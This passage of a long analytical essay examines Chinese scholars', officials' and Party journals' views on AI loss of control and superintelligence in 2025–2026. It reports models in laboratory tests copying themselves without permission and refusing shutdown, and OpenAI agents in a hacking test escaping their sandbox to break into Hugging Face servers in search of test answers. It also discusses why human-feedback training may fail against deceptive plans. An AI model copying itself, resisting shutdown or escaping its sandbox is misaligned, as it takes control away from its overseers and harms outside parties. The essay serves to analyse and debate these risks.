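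Fu ended the column by defending open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She granted that open models are easier to misuse, but argued that their faults are also easier for outsiders to find. Both points are true, but a fault that outsiders find can be fixed only in the next version, not in the copies already published. CnAISDA asked in its founding document for the means to contain the distribution of dangerous models, which would require finding the danger before publication.

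After R1, open models were also a Chinese commercial strength, so Fu's argument served a national interest as well as expressing a view about safety. But people with a more direct interest in open models conceded more about the risks. In March, researchers at Tencent wrote that publishing weights could lead to misuse and loss of control when others deployed the models, and researchers at Alibaba mentioned the risk of models helping people with weapons of mass destruction. Both groups also warned against too much regulation.

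Legal scholars reached a similar compromise with industry. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of China's two model AI laws, wrote an article in *Science* with co-authors including Alibaba's Fu Hongyu and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, they argued that Chinese regulation helps innovation because it applies to companies that offer AI services and exempts scientific research and open-source release. But they mentioned "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and asked Chinese developers for better evidence that their safety measures work.

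The research exemption matters most for loss of control, because a system could escape from a laboratory before any customer uses it. Zhou proposed in a solo essay that the State Council be able to suspend development of such systems, but the article he wrote with people from the companies concerned was milder.

### Warnings at the 2025 World AI Conference

Zheng Nanning, the engineer who had briefed the Politburo in April, gave the most detailed warning about loss of control at the Shanghai conference that July. He described a change from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" AI, meaning systems that understand goals, make plans and work with other AI agents. He said that AI was already showing some capacity for self-improvement, and that once it directed its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control" (Concordia AI's translation).

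AI development speeds up if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but it slows down if finding further improvements gets harder more quickly than AI systems get better at it. Scarce chips and slow experiments could also hold it back. Zheng's fear does not depend entirely on speed, though, because people could lose control of a slowly improving system if they stopped checking what it did.

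He then came close to criticising national policy. He said rapid deployment might give a company or country a temporary strategic advantage, but would probably make AI harder to explain and weaken human oversight. Only one slide of his speech covered safety and governance.

CnAISDA organised the conference's first plenary session on safety, where CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While visiting China, Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and with science ministry officials. The same week, Xue and Fu signed the IDAIS statement on AI systems that deceive people.

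Safety took up about as much of the conference's wider programme as in 2024. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among more than 100 smaller events, up from 15 the year before, and found that Li Qiang's main messages had hardly changed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had worked for years on safety cooperation with Americans, wrote in Huanqiu that she kept hearing the words innovation, open source, openness and cooperation at the conference. She also noted that more than 40 large models and 60 intelligent robots were on show.

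### Applying AI first

In its annual work report in March 2025, the government added large models and robots to its "AI+" programme, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, but did not mention AI safety. The legislature promised only to study a possible AI law. But the state did add AI to the risks that officials must monitor under the national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial trouble. In September a standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI emergencies into four levels of severity. They cover illegal content, data leaks and cyberattacks, but not loss of control.

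Scholars' attention also shifted toward innovation and growth. The second 2025 issue of *IPP Quarterly*, which Zheng Yongnian edits at the South China University of Technology, has a section on Chinese AI "in the post-DeepSeek era". Jia Kai, who warned that year against comparing AI with nuclear weapons, co-wrote an article on how China could build a better environment for innovation, and another contributor wrote about strategies for catching up. Zheng wrote about knowledge and innovation, but he also warned that year that AI could turn people into a "shepherd society".

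Di Dongsheng, an international-relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, went further in *China's AI Strategy*, an essay on the competition with Washington. He proposed that China use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure "to encourage as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI". His headline, "Encircling the Cities from the Countryside", is Mao's phrase for winning the poorer areas first. The plan would make it harder for China to withdraw a model with a serious fault, because doing so would cut off the countries it had persuaded to depend on that model.

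Industry's voluntary safety commitments are also weaker than they look. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed CAICT's commitments in December 2024. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek and other important developers were "conspicuously absent" from the second round in July 2025, but Concordia AI says five new companies joined the original 17. Both accounts could be right if the organisers kept the old names on their website without asking those companies to sign again. The revised text no longer mentions AI agents, the systems most likely to act without supervision. AI Frontiers also reports that several Chinese companies signed separate international commitments at or after the 2024 Seoul summit, but that none had fulfilled them.

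CAICT's report of November 2025 fits this pattern, ranking loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT noted that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. This weakens the ranking, because institutes that seldom test for signs of escape will find few of them and may then judge the risk unlikely. That year, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 models in scenarios they had designed, and more than half showed some tendency to copy themselves without permission. The CAICT report also does not discuss weapons of mass destruction, the danger CAICT's head had stressed in July.

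### Li Yan's warning

Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading think tank close to China's national security authorities. In an autumn 2025 interview about the technology contest with the United States, she said AI and other digital technologies would bring "unprecedented uncertainty to the world" and named two global dangers.

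The first danger was that people could lose control of advanced AI systems that learn by themselves. Li noted that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had compared this danger to pandemics. The second was that uncertainty about technology would lead the great powers to misjudge each other. Without working arrangements for managing crises, a misjudgement could grow into a confrontation that neither side could stop.

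Li treated the dangers separately, but they could occur together. If a foreign AI system escaped and attacked a country's power grid, its government might mistake the attack for a deliberate strike and have little time to check. An arrangement for reporting such accidents would therefore be useful even to officials who think an escape unlikely. Li's case for the first danger is weaker than her case for the second. She relied on Guterres's comparison and on the idea of self-learning, but a system can learn by itself without tending to escape.

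Li spent much of the interview attacking American policy. She said that Washington had included "cognitive warfare", the attempt to influence how people think, in its military planning since 2015, and that ideologically slanted AI models now extended the reach of such efforts. She compared Washington's treatment of China with its earlier containment of the Soviet Union and Japan, and accused it of deregulating at home while building a small technological bloc abroad. She praised China for combining self-reliance and openness with the supervision of risks. Concordia AI, which reported the interview, found it notable that scholars so critical of the United States acknowledged both dangers.

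The warning was new for CICIR in addressing loss of control. In December 2024, the head of the office of its national security research centre acknowledged in an essay that scientific innovation might trigger catastrophes, called for measures against the misuse of AI in weapons of mass destruction, and listed developing more slowly than other countries as a risk. Concordia AI noted that this essay did not explicitly address loss of control. But the two writers work in different parts of CICIR, and one wrote a journal essay while the other gave an interview, so the contrast is weak evidence that CICIR's position changed.

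Li's other writing that year is calmer. In a July column for Huanqiu, she wrote that Trump's return had coincided with DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that competition in AI was now fuelling the wider technology contest. In a later Huanqiu column about a November conference, she wrote that AI was still at an early stage and would take a long historical period to transform society. Her position is therefore close to CAICT's, as she takes loss of control seriously but does not expect it soon.

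### More worry or a diplomatic opening?

Chinese scholars may have given these warnings because more powerful Chinese AI made them more worried, or because American withdrawal gave China a chance to lead on safety and win friends. Neither explains the views of Xue, Zeng and Yao, who were alarmed well before January 2025. American withdrawal also does not explain the plan for CnAISDA, which its founders made before the American election.

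The diplomatic explanation also fits poorly with what Chinese diplomats said. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, an American official said that Washington would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. This gave China a clear opening, but its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke at the same session mainly about fair access, autonomous weapons and terrorists. He referred to loss of control only in the familiar formula that AI must remain under human control. Chinese diplomats mostly used the opening to offer help with development. They gave scholars who feared a catastrophe a better platform but seldom repeated their warnings.

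Li gave a version of the capability argument in a 2026 essay for HK01, a Hong Kong news site. She wrote that the countries furthest ahead meet new dangers first, including loss of control and cyberattacks by AI agents, and that China and the United States were now level. She thought a single country had almost no room for trial and error, because one serious accident could harm all of humanity. She suggested that the two governments notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

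Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the telecoms company Huawei, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were discussing, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". Xu has an interest in faster development. If he is right, though, concern in China will lag behind the capability of Chinese AI, and little concern would have been visible in 2025.

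The capability explanation fits the newcomers of 2025 better than the veterans, since Zheng and Yu spoke in China and Li mostly addressed Chinese readers. A third explanation, that official statements had made the subject safe for cautious people to discuss, also fits the newcomers. In April the Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, and in September the second AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control an official principle. Zheng may instead have influenced the official position, because he briefed the Politburo before it issued its warning.

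The two explanations predict different evidence.

| Evidence | If rising capability caused the worry | If American withdrawal created an opening | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | More warnings whenever Chinese models improve | More warnings when Washington withdraws, and around summits | R1 and Trump's return fell on the same day |
| Audience | Chinese readers and officials | Foreign readers and diplomats | Zheng and Li mostly Chinese, Fu mostly foreign |
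| Models that cause concern | Chinese ones as well as American | Mainly American ones | The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested both |
| Remedy | Binding tests and limits at home | Dialogues, UN bodies and shared principles | CnAISDA does no testing, but Zhou wants a power to halt training |

DeepSeek's rise and the change in US policy coincided, so counting warnings before and after January 2025 cannot separate their effects. A period with only one of the two causes would be more informative. Xiao and colleagues record that Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Chinese models, meanwhile, kept improving. If the warnings had mainly been a way to take advantage of American absence, they should have faded as the United States re-engaged. Li was still giving such warnings in 2026, but in an essay that recommended the dialogue, for which shared danger was the natural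 argument.

Requests that required China to give something up regardless of US actions would be stronger evidence. Zhou's "safety valve" comes closest, because it would let the State Council stop a Chinese laboratory without waiting for an equivalent American measure. Yet in the same essay Zhou argues that China needs a comprehensive AI law to gain influence over global rules, so even he gives both reasons.

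## October 2025 to July 2026: the dispute over superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would apply to Chinese as well as American laboratories, so a Chinese scholar who signed was asking China to give something up. Over the next nine months Chinese academics argued about whether superintelligence was a danger, a marketing term or a turning point in human existence, while writers in Party journals insisted that AI was only a tool.

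### A prohibition with two conditions

The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Companies could still build narrower tools for medicine, energy and education, which the institute says it wants.

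The pause letter would have stopped the training of all models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The 2025 statement would let companies train stronger models for now, but the restriction it calls for has no end date. Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. Drug regulation supports his point, since a company may not sell a medicine until trials have shown that it is safe, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But regulators don't ask the public to approve each drug, so the comparison applies only to the statement's scientific condition.

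A government that wanted to enforce the statement would need to draw a line well short of superintelligence, because nobody can tell from a training plan whether the finished model will outperform all humans. The early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS participants proposed in Venice are an example of such a line. The government would also need to know whose public must consent. The institute published the statement with a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, but neither an American nor a Chinese majority can consent for the other country's people.

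### The Chinese signatories

The statement had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and more than 130,000 by February 2026, according to Yang and colleagues at Fudan. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named two Chinese signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Future of Life Institute also listed Peng Zhang, an AI executive who is probably the head of Zhipu AI. MIRI quotes Yao as warning in June 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough.

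None of these people is a governance scholar. The evidence that governance scholars joined comes from Zeng Yi, who spoke at Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026. In Pekingnology's transcript, he refers to the superintelligence statement as something that he, Xue Lan and the American physicist Max Tegmark had all backed. Zeng's spoken English leaves some doubt about exactly what Xue did, but Xue was on the same panel and did not correct him. The institute's announcements do not mention Fu Ying or Gao Qiqi, but they name only a few dozen of the signatories, so the omission is weak evidence that the two did not sign.

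Xue's support matters more than Zeng's, because Zeng had signed nearly every joint text, whereas none that Xue had signed before called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But signing the statement does not show how likely Xue thinks a disaster is. A scholar who expects superintelligence in fifty years can easily support a prohibition, because on that timeline it would forbid nothing anyone is about to do.

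Yao, Xue and Zeng, who all help lead CnAISDA, were acting as individuals when they backed a measure that the Chinese government has never proposed.

### Zeng Yi in the Party's newspaper

On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily* ran a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators, Peng Fei, under the headline "Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?" (为何全球关注超级人工智能). China Daily published English excerpts a month later as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

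Zeng distinguished AGI, which he regards as an information-processing tool, from superintelligence, which he expects to surpass people in every respect and become a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness. People would not understand many of its thoughts, which would make it harder to control. He did not claim to know whether it would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error.

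He was less worried about privacy leaks and disinformation, because testers can attack a model, developers can fix the weakness, and evaluators can check the fix before the cycle repeats. This works as long as everyone survives each failure and can try again.

He thinks the usual way of teaching a model human values, reinforcement learning from human feedback, will probably fail for superintelligence. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. It depends on people being able to judge the answers. Suppose a model offers two plans, one safe and one with a hidden harm. If raters choose the safe plan 90% of the time, training pushes the model towards safe plans. If they cannot tell the plans apart and choose each half the time, the model learns nothing about the harm. If the harmful plan looks better and they choose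 the safe one only 30% of the time, more training makes the model more dangerous.

Some researchers hope to help the raters with a second AI system that looks for hidden harms and explains them. That system would need both the ability to find the harms and the honesty to report them. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University identifies a similar difficulty in his 2025 paper on catastrophic risk, arguing that superalignment contains a paradox because the weak have to defeat the strong.

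Zeng instead proposes that a superintelligence should develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, and so move from obeying ethical rules to having morality. The proposal is attractive because rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and a system far more capable than the writers will encounter situations they did not foresee. Moral concern could guide it where no rule applies.

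It is much harder to say how anyone would know that this had worked. Testers observe behaviour, and a system that cared about people would behave under test much like one that had learned to appear caring. Real altruism could also cause trouble, because a superintelligence convinced that it knew what was good for people might overrule them for their own benefit. It would then violate the requirement, in the statement Zeng signed, that superintelligence be controllable. He may want both control and morality, with control first, but the interview does not explain how people would move from one to the other.

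He argues for going slowly because a mistake, unlike a delay, might be irreversible. The argument holds for a short delay on quite modest assumptions. Suppose a superintelligence would benefit people for the next 100 years, and building it now carries a 10% chance of losing everything for good. Waiting two years would lose 2% of the benefits, which is worthwhile if the extra time lowers the chance of disaster to 8%.

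A long delay is harder to justify. In 2023 Zeng said that finding reasons for a superintelligence to protect people might take decades. On the same figures, waiting 30 years would lose 30% of the benefits, which is more than the whole risk it could remove. Someone who wants to wait that long must think that disaster is much more likely than 10%, or that the human future is far longer than a century. Writers on existential risk usually believe the second, and if the benefits would last 1,000 years, a 30-year wait would lose only 3% of them.

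Zeng also argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation. He wanted an "efficient and effective" international institution to coordinate AI governance. He also wanted to deepen existing efforts, including the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. He said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence while there are no rules. That includes China, although he did not name it there.

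Zeng was milder in this interview than in the statement he had signed. In China Daily's excerpts, he asks people to "slow down a bit" but never calls for a prohibition. That word appears only in the editors' introduction, where they call the prohibition "temporary" and do not mention that Zeng supported it.

In September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle, which gave editors at *People's Daily* official backing to print warnings about it. They had less backing to print advice to slow down, because the government was promoting AI throughout the economy. Publication of the conversation with Zeng therefore shows that the subject was open and that a well-known scientist could urge caution on domestic readers, but not that the leadership agreed with him. The piece was not an editorial, and China Daily added that the views were not necessarily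 its own. Zeng was also not relaying someone else's message, since he had said much the same to the UN Security Council in 2023.

### Zeng and Xue on Capitol Hill

Zeng and Xue joined Sanders's panel by video on 29 April 2026. The other panellists were Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The livestream lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

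The invitation was controversial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, and the *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's reply that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down together.

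When Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating in giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, Zeng sided with Hinton but gave no figure of his own. He said AI could escape control if people handed it decisions or failed to notice whether, when and how they should step in. He said the second was becoming more likely because AI systems process information too fast for people to spot a risk in time.

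He also argued that a catastrophe does not require superintelligence. He said companies want the public to believe that present systems understand people, and some users firmly believe it. One journalist refused to accept Zeng's word that AI has no emotions. People who trust a system that does not understand what "love" means may give it responsibilities it cannot bear. His 2023 warning of a short-term extinction risk had lacked this explanation.

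Zeng called AI a mirror. His Beijing institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart to each in human society, which he took to mean that models learn bad conduct from records of human conduct. He concluded that people should become kinder, including to animals, so that a future superintelligence has something better to learn from. The 94 classes are decent evidence about the motives that models imitate but weaker evidence about the means a model could use, because a person who wants to survive cannot copy himself onto a thousand servers. It would also take generations for kinder behavior to change the training data.

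Xue said less about danger, partly because nobody asked him about it. In the exchanges transcribed in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Sanders asked him about international institutions, Chinese regulation and geopolitics. Xue gave three reasons why international efforts had been weak:

- uncertainty about the risks, so that people may not see what lies ahead;
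- the "pacing problem", in which technology changes much faster than the rules;
- rivalry, which makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design guardrails together.

He rejected the idea that the United States and China are in a race, arguing that a disruptive innovation elsewhere could change the whole field. He wanted the two countries to work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

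Xue's account of Chinese regulation is in tension with the superintelligence prohibition he had apparently endorsed. Under agile governance, he said, officials act quickly, accept a few gaps in the rules and fix them later. They work with companies to identify risks and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. This suits chatbots, whose failures leave time for repair. The superintelligence statement would bar anyone from proceeding until scientists agree that the first attempt will be safe. The two views are compatible if Xue regards superintelligence as an exception to agile governance, but he did not say whether he does.

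### "Never" at the World Peace Forum

On 4 July 2026 Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction has always been there, because nobody has yet found a way to stop AI exploiting human weaknesses. Guancha.cn, a Chinese news site, took its headline from the remark about extinction. Zeng also said that people who want to give up their responsibility have already reached the moment of losing control, and that people should never use AI to make their decisions because nobody could ever build a mathematically safe AI.

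He had explained the mathematics to Sanders. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics on a foundation that was complete, consistent and decidable. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. It follows that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe.

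Zeng draws a stronger conclusion than the theorems allow. They rule out any single method that works on every program, but engineers do prove that particular programs have particular properties. The practical obstacles are that a large model has billions of numbers whose joint effect nobody understands, and that nobody can define "safe for humanity" precisely enough to prove it. His doubts about provable safety are therefore reasonable for the models that companies now build.

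His rule about decisions is too broad, since nobody has proved spam filters perfectly safe, yet they decide which emails people see. A better rule would depend on how bad a wrong decision could be and whether anyone could reverse it. That rule would still keep AI away from nuclear weapons, the case Zeng had stressed to Sanders.

The superintelligence statement would lift its prohibition only if scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely. They can reach such agreement without proof, as they do about aircraft safety. If the statement required proof and Zeng's theorem were right, the prohibition would be permanent. Zeng does not seem to want that, since he still hopes for a "super altruistic" AI after a scientific breakthrough.

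### Is "superintelligence" a sales term?

Wu Jing, a philosopher at Nanjing Normal University, and her colleague Dong Yize argue in *超级智能是AI领域的新"话术"吗* ("Is Superintelligence Just Another Buzzword in AI", 2026) that AI companies and some media have hyped a concept with a vague technical definition and overlooked its risks. In their view, the hype stirs up anxiety and is meant to win investment and other resources, influence over public debate, and commercial and technological hegemony. The word 话术 in the title means something like a salesman's patter.

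Dong Ting, in the argument about Western agendas, attributed self-serving definitions of risk to states as well as firms. Wu and Dong Yize focus on capital. Their keywords include "the logic of capital", and their article came out of a provincial research project criticising platform capitalism. Authors working on such a project would look first for a commercial motive, but the motive may still be real. Meta named a research division after superintelligence while it was competing for customers and staff.

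The charge of vagueness is easy to check, because people who take superintelligence seriously define it differently.

| Who uses the word | What it means | Must the system be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardin, for the Future of Life Institute | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | No |
| Zeng, in China Daily | A life-like entity that surpasses human intelligence in all respects | Yes |
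| Yang and colleagues | An agent that people may understand as having first-person experience, self-preservation and its own ways of acting | It seems so |

Even translators switch between the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI". The English edition of Yang and colleagues' report refers to the new risks of superintelligence, while the Chinese edition from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance refers to those of AGI.

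A vague definition of superintelligence weakens the proposed prohibition more than the warning. People can recognise a danger without agreeing on its exact threshold, but a prohibition has to tell companies what they may not build. A company could escape one that used Zeng's definition by denying that its model was conscious. Wu and Dong Yize therefore have a good argument against the statement as a draft law, whatever its signatories' motives.

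Their argument about motive fits the industry better than it fits the signatories, who, like those of the pause letter, want to stop the product from being built. Zeng agrees with them that companies exaggerate how much present systems understand, but he considers the exaggeration dangerous because it leads people to trust the systems too much.

### Yang Qingfeng's reply

Yang (2026) answers this kind of criticism in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), published in the same issue of *Yuejiang Xuekan* (阅江学刊). He accepts that the industry is using the media to build up a fantasy of superintelligence, and that scholars who call it sales talk or entertainment have noticed a real harm. But he thinks dwelling on this misdirects the discussion, because it leaves out what superintelligence means for existence.

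Yang uses "existence" in the sense of 存在论 (ontology), the branch of philosophy that asks what it is to be something at all. The Chinese term for existential risk, 生存性风险, uses a different word, meaning survival. English uses "existential" for both, so a translated sentence about AI's "existential" significance may have nothing to do with extinction. Yang asks what happens to the meaning of being human when something else can know, judge and act. He proposes a "functional interpretation", under which a superintelligence might be able to solve puzzles about existence that experience alone cannot settle.

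Wu and Dong Yize ask who benefits from the word "superintelligence", while Yang asks what it would mean if superintelligence existed. Each could be right, since a philosopher can examine an idea even while advertisers misuse it. But Yang does not answer the complaint that the term is vague, and he makes it vaguer by placing its meaning beyond experience. Nobody could test such a claim, so advertisers could easily use it too.

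Yang also seems to argue from a premise he had rejected. In his 2025 paper on continuity, he denied that AI develops smoothly into superintelligence, but in the reply he treats superintelligence "from the continuity view" as AI's future stage. He may be granting his opponents' premise for the sake of argument.

### The Fudan report on an age of superintelligence

In June 2026 Yang and his colleagues developed the philosophical approach into a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, for a forum at that year's World AI Conference. Its expert advisers included Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the law professor Zhang Ping of Peking University and Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Yang and colleagues criticise the common assumptions that AI develops continuously, that people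 can sort it into levels, and that it is an instrument. They call the last assumption short-sighted because it hides how advanced AI differs from ordinary tools.

Yang and colleagues' main claim is that superintelligence brings "spherical risk", an image they take from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared spheres. A spherical risk is a change in people's surroundings. If AI systems choose people's news, doctors and jobs, and advise the officials who hear their complaints, each system might pass its inspection while people lose the ability to live without them. Regulators usually think of a risk as something a product does to somebody, so the European Union's AI Act sorts systems into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. Yang and colleagues point out that the technical standards needed to apply the stricter grades were not ready on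 schedule.

The idea describes gradual dependence well. It is less useful for a sudden escape, where one system affects everyone else, because a regulator trying to prevent that would still need to know which system to inspect. Using "existential" for both broadens the concept but gives officials less guidance on what to do first.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose ethical contracts between people and machines. They call these positive contracts, in contrast to alliances that states form under pressure and can leave once they are strong enough. An "Ethicist AI" would run software that watches for "ethical friction" while an AI system works, suspends any conflict and sends it to people for a decision. The software would handle conflicts with a four-valued logic, which usually allows a statement to be true, false, both or neither. Suppose one rule allows a hospital's AI agent to tell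 a patient's family about an illness and another forbids it. An ordinary program might follow whichever rule it read last. Under four-valued logic, "the agent may tell them" is both true and false, so the agent stops and asks a doctor.

This design is sensible for today's agents, as long as there are few enough conflicts for people to decide. With a superintelligence, the contract has the same fault that Yang and colleagues find in alliances, which is that a party that becomes much stronger than the others can leave. A contract that depends on the stronger party's goodwill works only if developers have already solved alignment. The system would also have to notice and report its own conflicts, or the Ethicist AI would have to catch it hiding them.

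Yang's earlier remedy has a similar gap. His 2025 paper reviewed two ways of holding back superintelligence. One, which he called controversial, is to feed models synthetic data until their performance collapses. The other is to weaken them through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. He also noted that the philosopher who proposed the "Gödel bomb", apparently the self-destruct device in Zhao Tingyang's writing, had abandoned it. Yang suggested instead that a superintelligence should treat "humans as ends" as its highest principle. It would then shut down when ordered to, and would not talk people out of the order or copy itself to survive. This is a clear account of how a good superintelligence would behave, and a laboratory could use it to test present models, but Yang does not explain how to make a superintelligence accept the principle.

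Zhang Ping thinks lawyers urgently need to decide who pays when several AI agents working together cause harm. Courts could settle that without any theory of existence, and the answer would give companies a reason to monitor their agents.

### The tool view in Party journals

The instrumental view that the Fudan group criticised appeared in two Party journals that summer. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a sister journal of the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays on what people need more of as AI grows stronger. Yang Jianlei, a professor of computer science at Beihang University, wrote that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. He described large models as statistical systems that compress data and make predictions, with no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. He regards panic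 about machines replacing people as one of several "fogs" (迷雾) that could lead China into strategic misjudgement.

He supports this with Marx's account of machines as past human labour in material form, which extends human powers. He sees AI, like a loom, as an instrument of production whose purpose is to free people from dull and dangerous work. Wang Xiaowei's companion essay draws a less reassuring conclusion from Marx. Wang thinks technology reshapes society and people themselves, so it must come under public control and not become capital's means of dominating people. He worries about people who confide in chatbots and stop maintaining human friendships, and people who leave their writing and reasoning to models.

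*Qiushi* itself took up the theme on 15 July in *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology forever remain a human tool"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, which the newsletter *Sinocism* translated. The commentary states that however fine the algorithms and vast the computing clusters, AI remains in essence materialised labour and an extension of human intellect. Almost the same sentence appears in Yang Jianlei's essay. Such a close match in sister journals five weeks apart suggests an agreed formula more than two independent conclusions.

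Wen Ping warns that if people let algorithms decide who receives information, resources and opportunities, and can neither understand nor question those algorithms, they become "data nodes". The commentary calls for better laws, ethical review from research through to use, clear company liability and public education. It also draws on the old Chinese distinction between the Way (道) and the implement (器), in which purposes should govern tools.

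On this account, people bring loss of control on themselves, or the owners of the machines impose it on everyone else. Zeng made nearly the same point at the World Peace Forum, when he equated loss of control with people giving up their responsibility. The tool view is a good guide to that danger. It also rules out blaming a product's will for harm that the company could have prevented.

### Control without consciousness

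The tool view does not answer the argument that Xue, Gao and their co-authors made in *Science*, because a system that plans towards an unwanted goal may resist control whether or not it is conscious. A chess program does not want to win, but it will still take a careless opponent's queen. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that was a tool in every sense Yang Jianlei describes. It spread across the early internet far faster than the student had intended and disabled thousands of computers, and for some time he could not stop it.

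A Marxist could reply that people were responsible because they chose the program's goal and built the machines it ran on. That is true, but it establishes only who is to blame, not whether anyone can stop the system. Yang Jianlei adds to the difficulty by writing that factory machines are changing from passive tools into agents (智能体) that perceive and decide. As tools make more decisions, it becomes less reassuring that they have no mind. Similarly, in the shutdown experiments that CAICT described in January 2026, a model's refusal was equally awkward whether or not it felt anything.

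Zeng's interview is open to the opposite objection because he attributes the danger of superintelligence partly to its future consciousness. A reader who accepts the Marxist account of machines can dismiss that part of his argument. The objection would not affect his remarks on hidden errors, speed and misplaced trust, which concern what a system does and what people can see of it.

The Party journals' formula, "forever remain a human tool", is also partly a statement of what people should ensure. Yang Jianlei writes that people do not really want to develop another mind independent of humanity. Taken as a plan, this comes close to the superintelligence statement, because a country that wanted only tools would have no reason to build Zeng's life-like entity. Yang Jianlei instead concludes that China should clear away its fears and use the new five-year plan to catch up and lead. Still, he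 asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and Wen Ping's ethical review would begin at the research stage. Reviewers could use it to halt a dangerous project if they tested systems for signs of evading control as well as for their effects on human judgement.

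## July to November 2026: escaped agents and new calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They had inferred that the platform might hold material about the test. The science writer Fang Shimin (2026) recounts in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger of AI really?") that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

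### *Qiushi* on the break-in

On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). The byline may be a pen name, since it sounds the same as 忠言 ("honest advice"). Zhong Yan begins by saying that what people have long worried about has finally happened.

OpenAI's researchers had loosened the safety limits on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model to test how complex an attack the models could carry out, but had still forbidden them direct access to the internet. Zhong Yan compares the agents to a pupil who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

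To explain why the agents did this, Zhong Yan uses Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. The machine uses up the whole Earth making them and removes whatever stands in its way, without any malice toward people. Zhong Yan concludes that an AI system may end up doing something unsafe even if everything people say to it is safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined.

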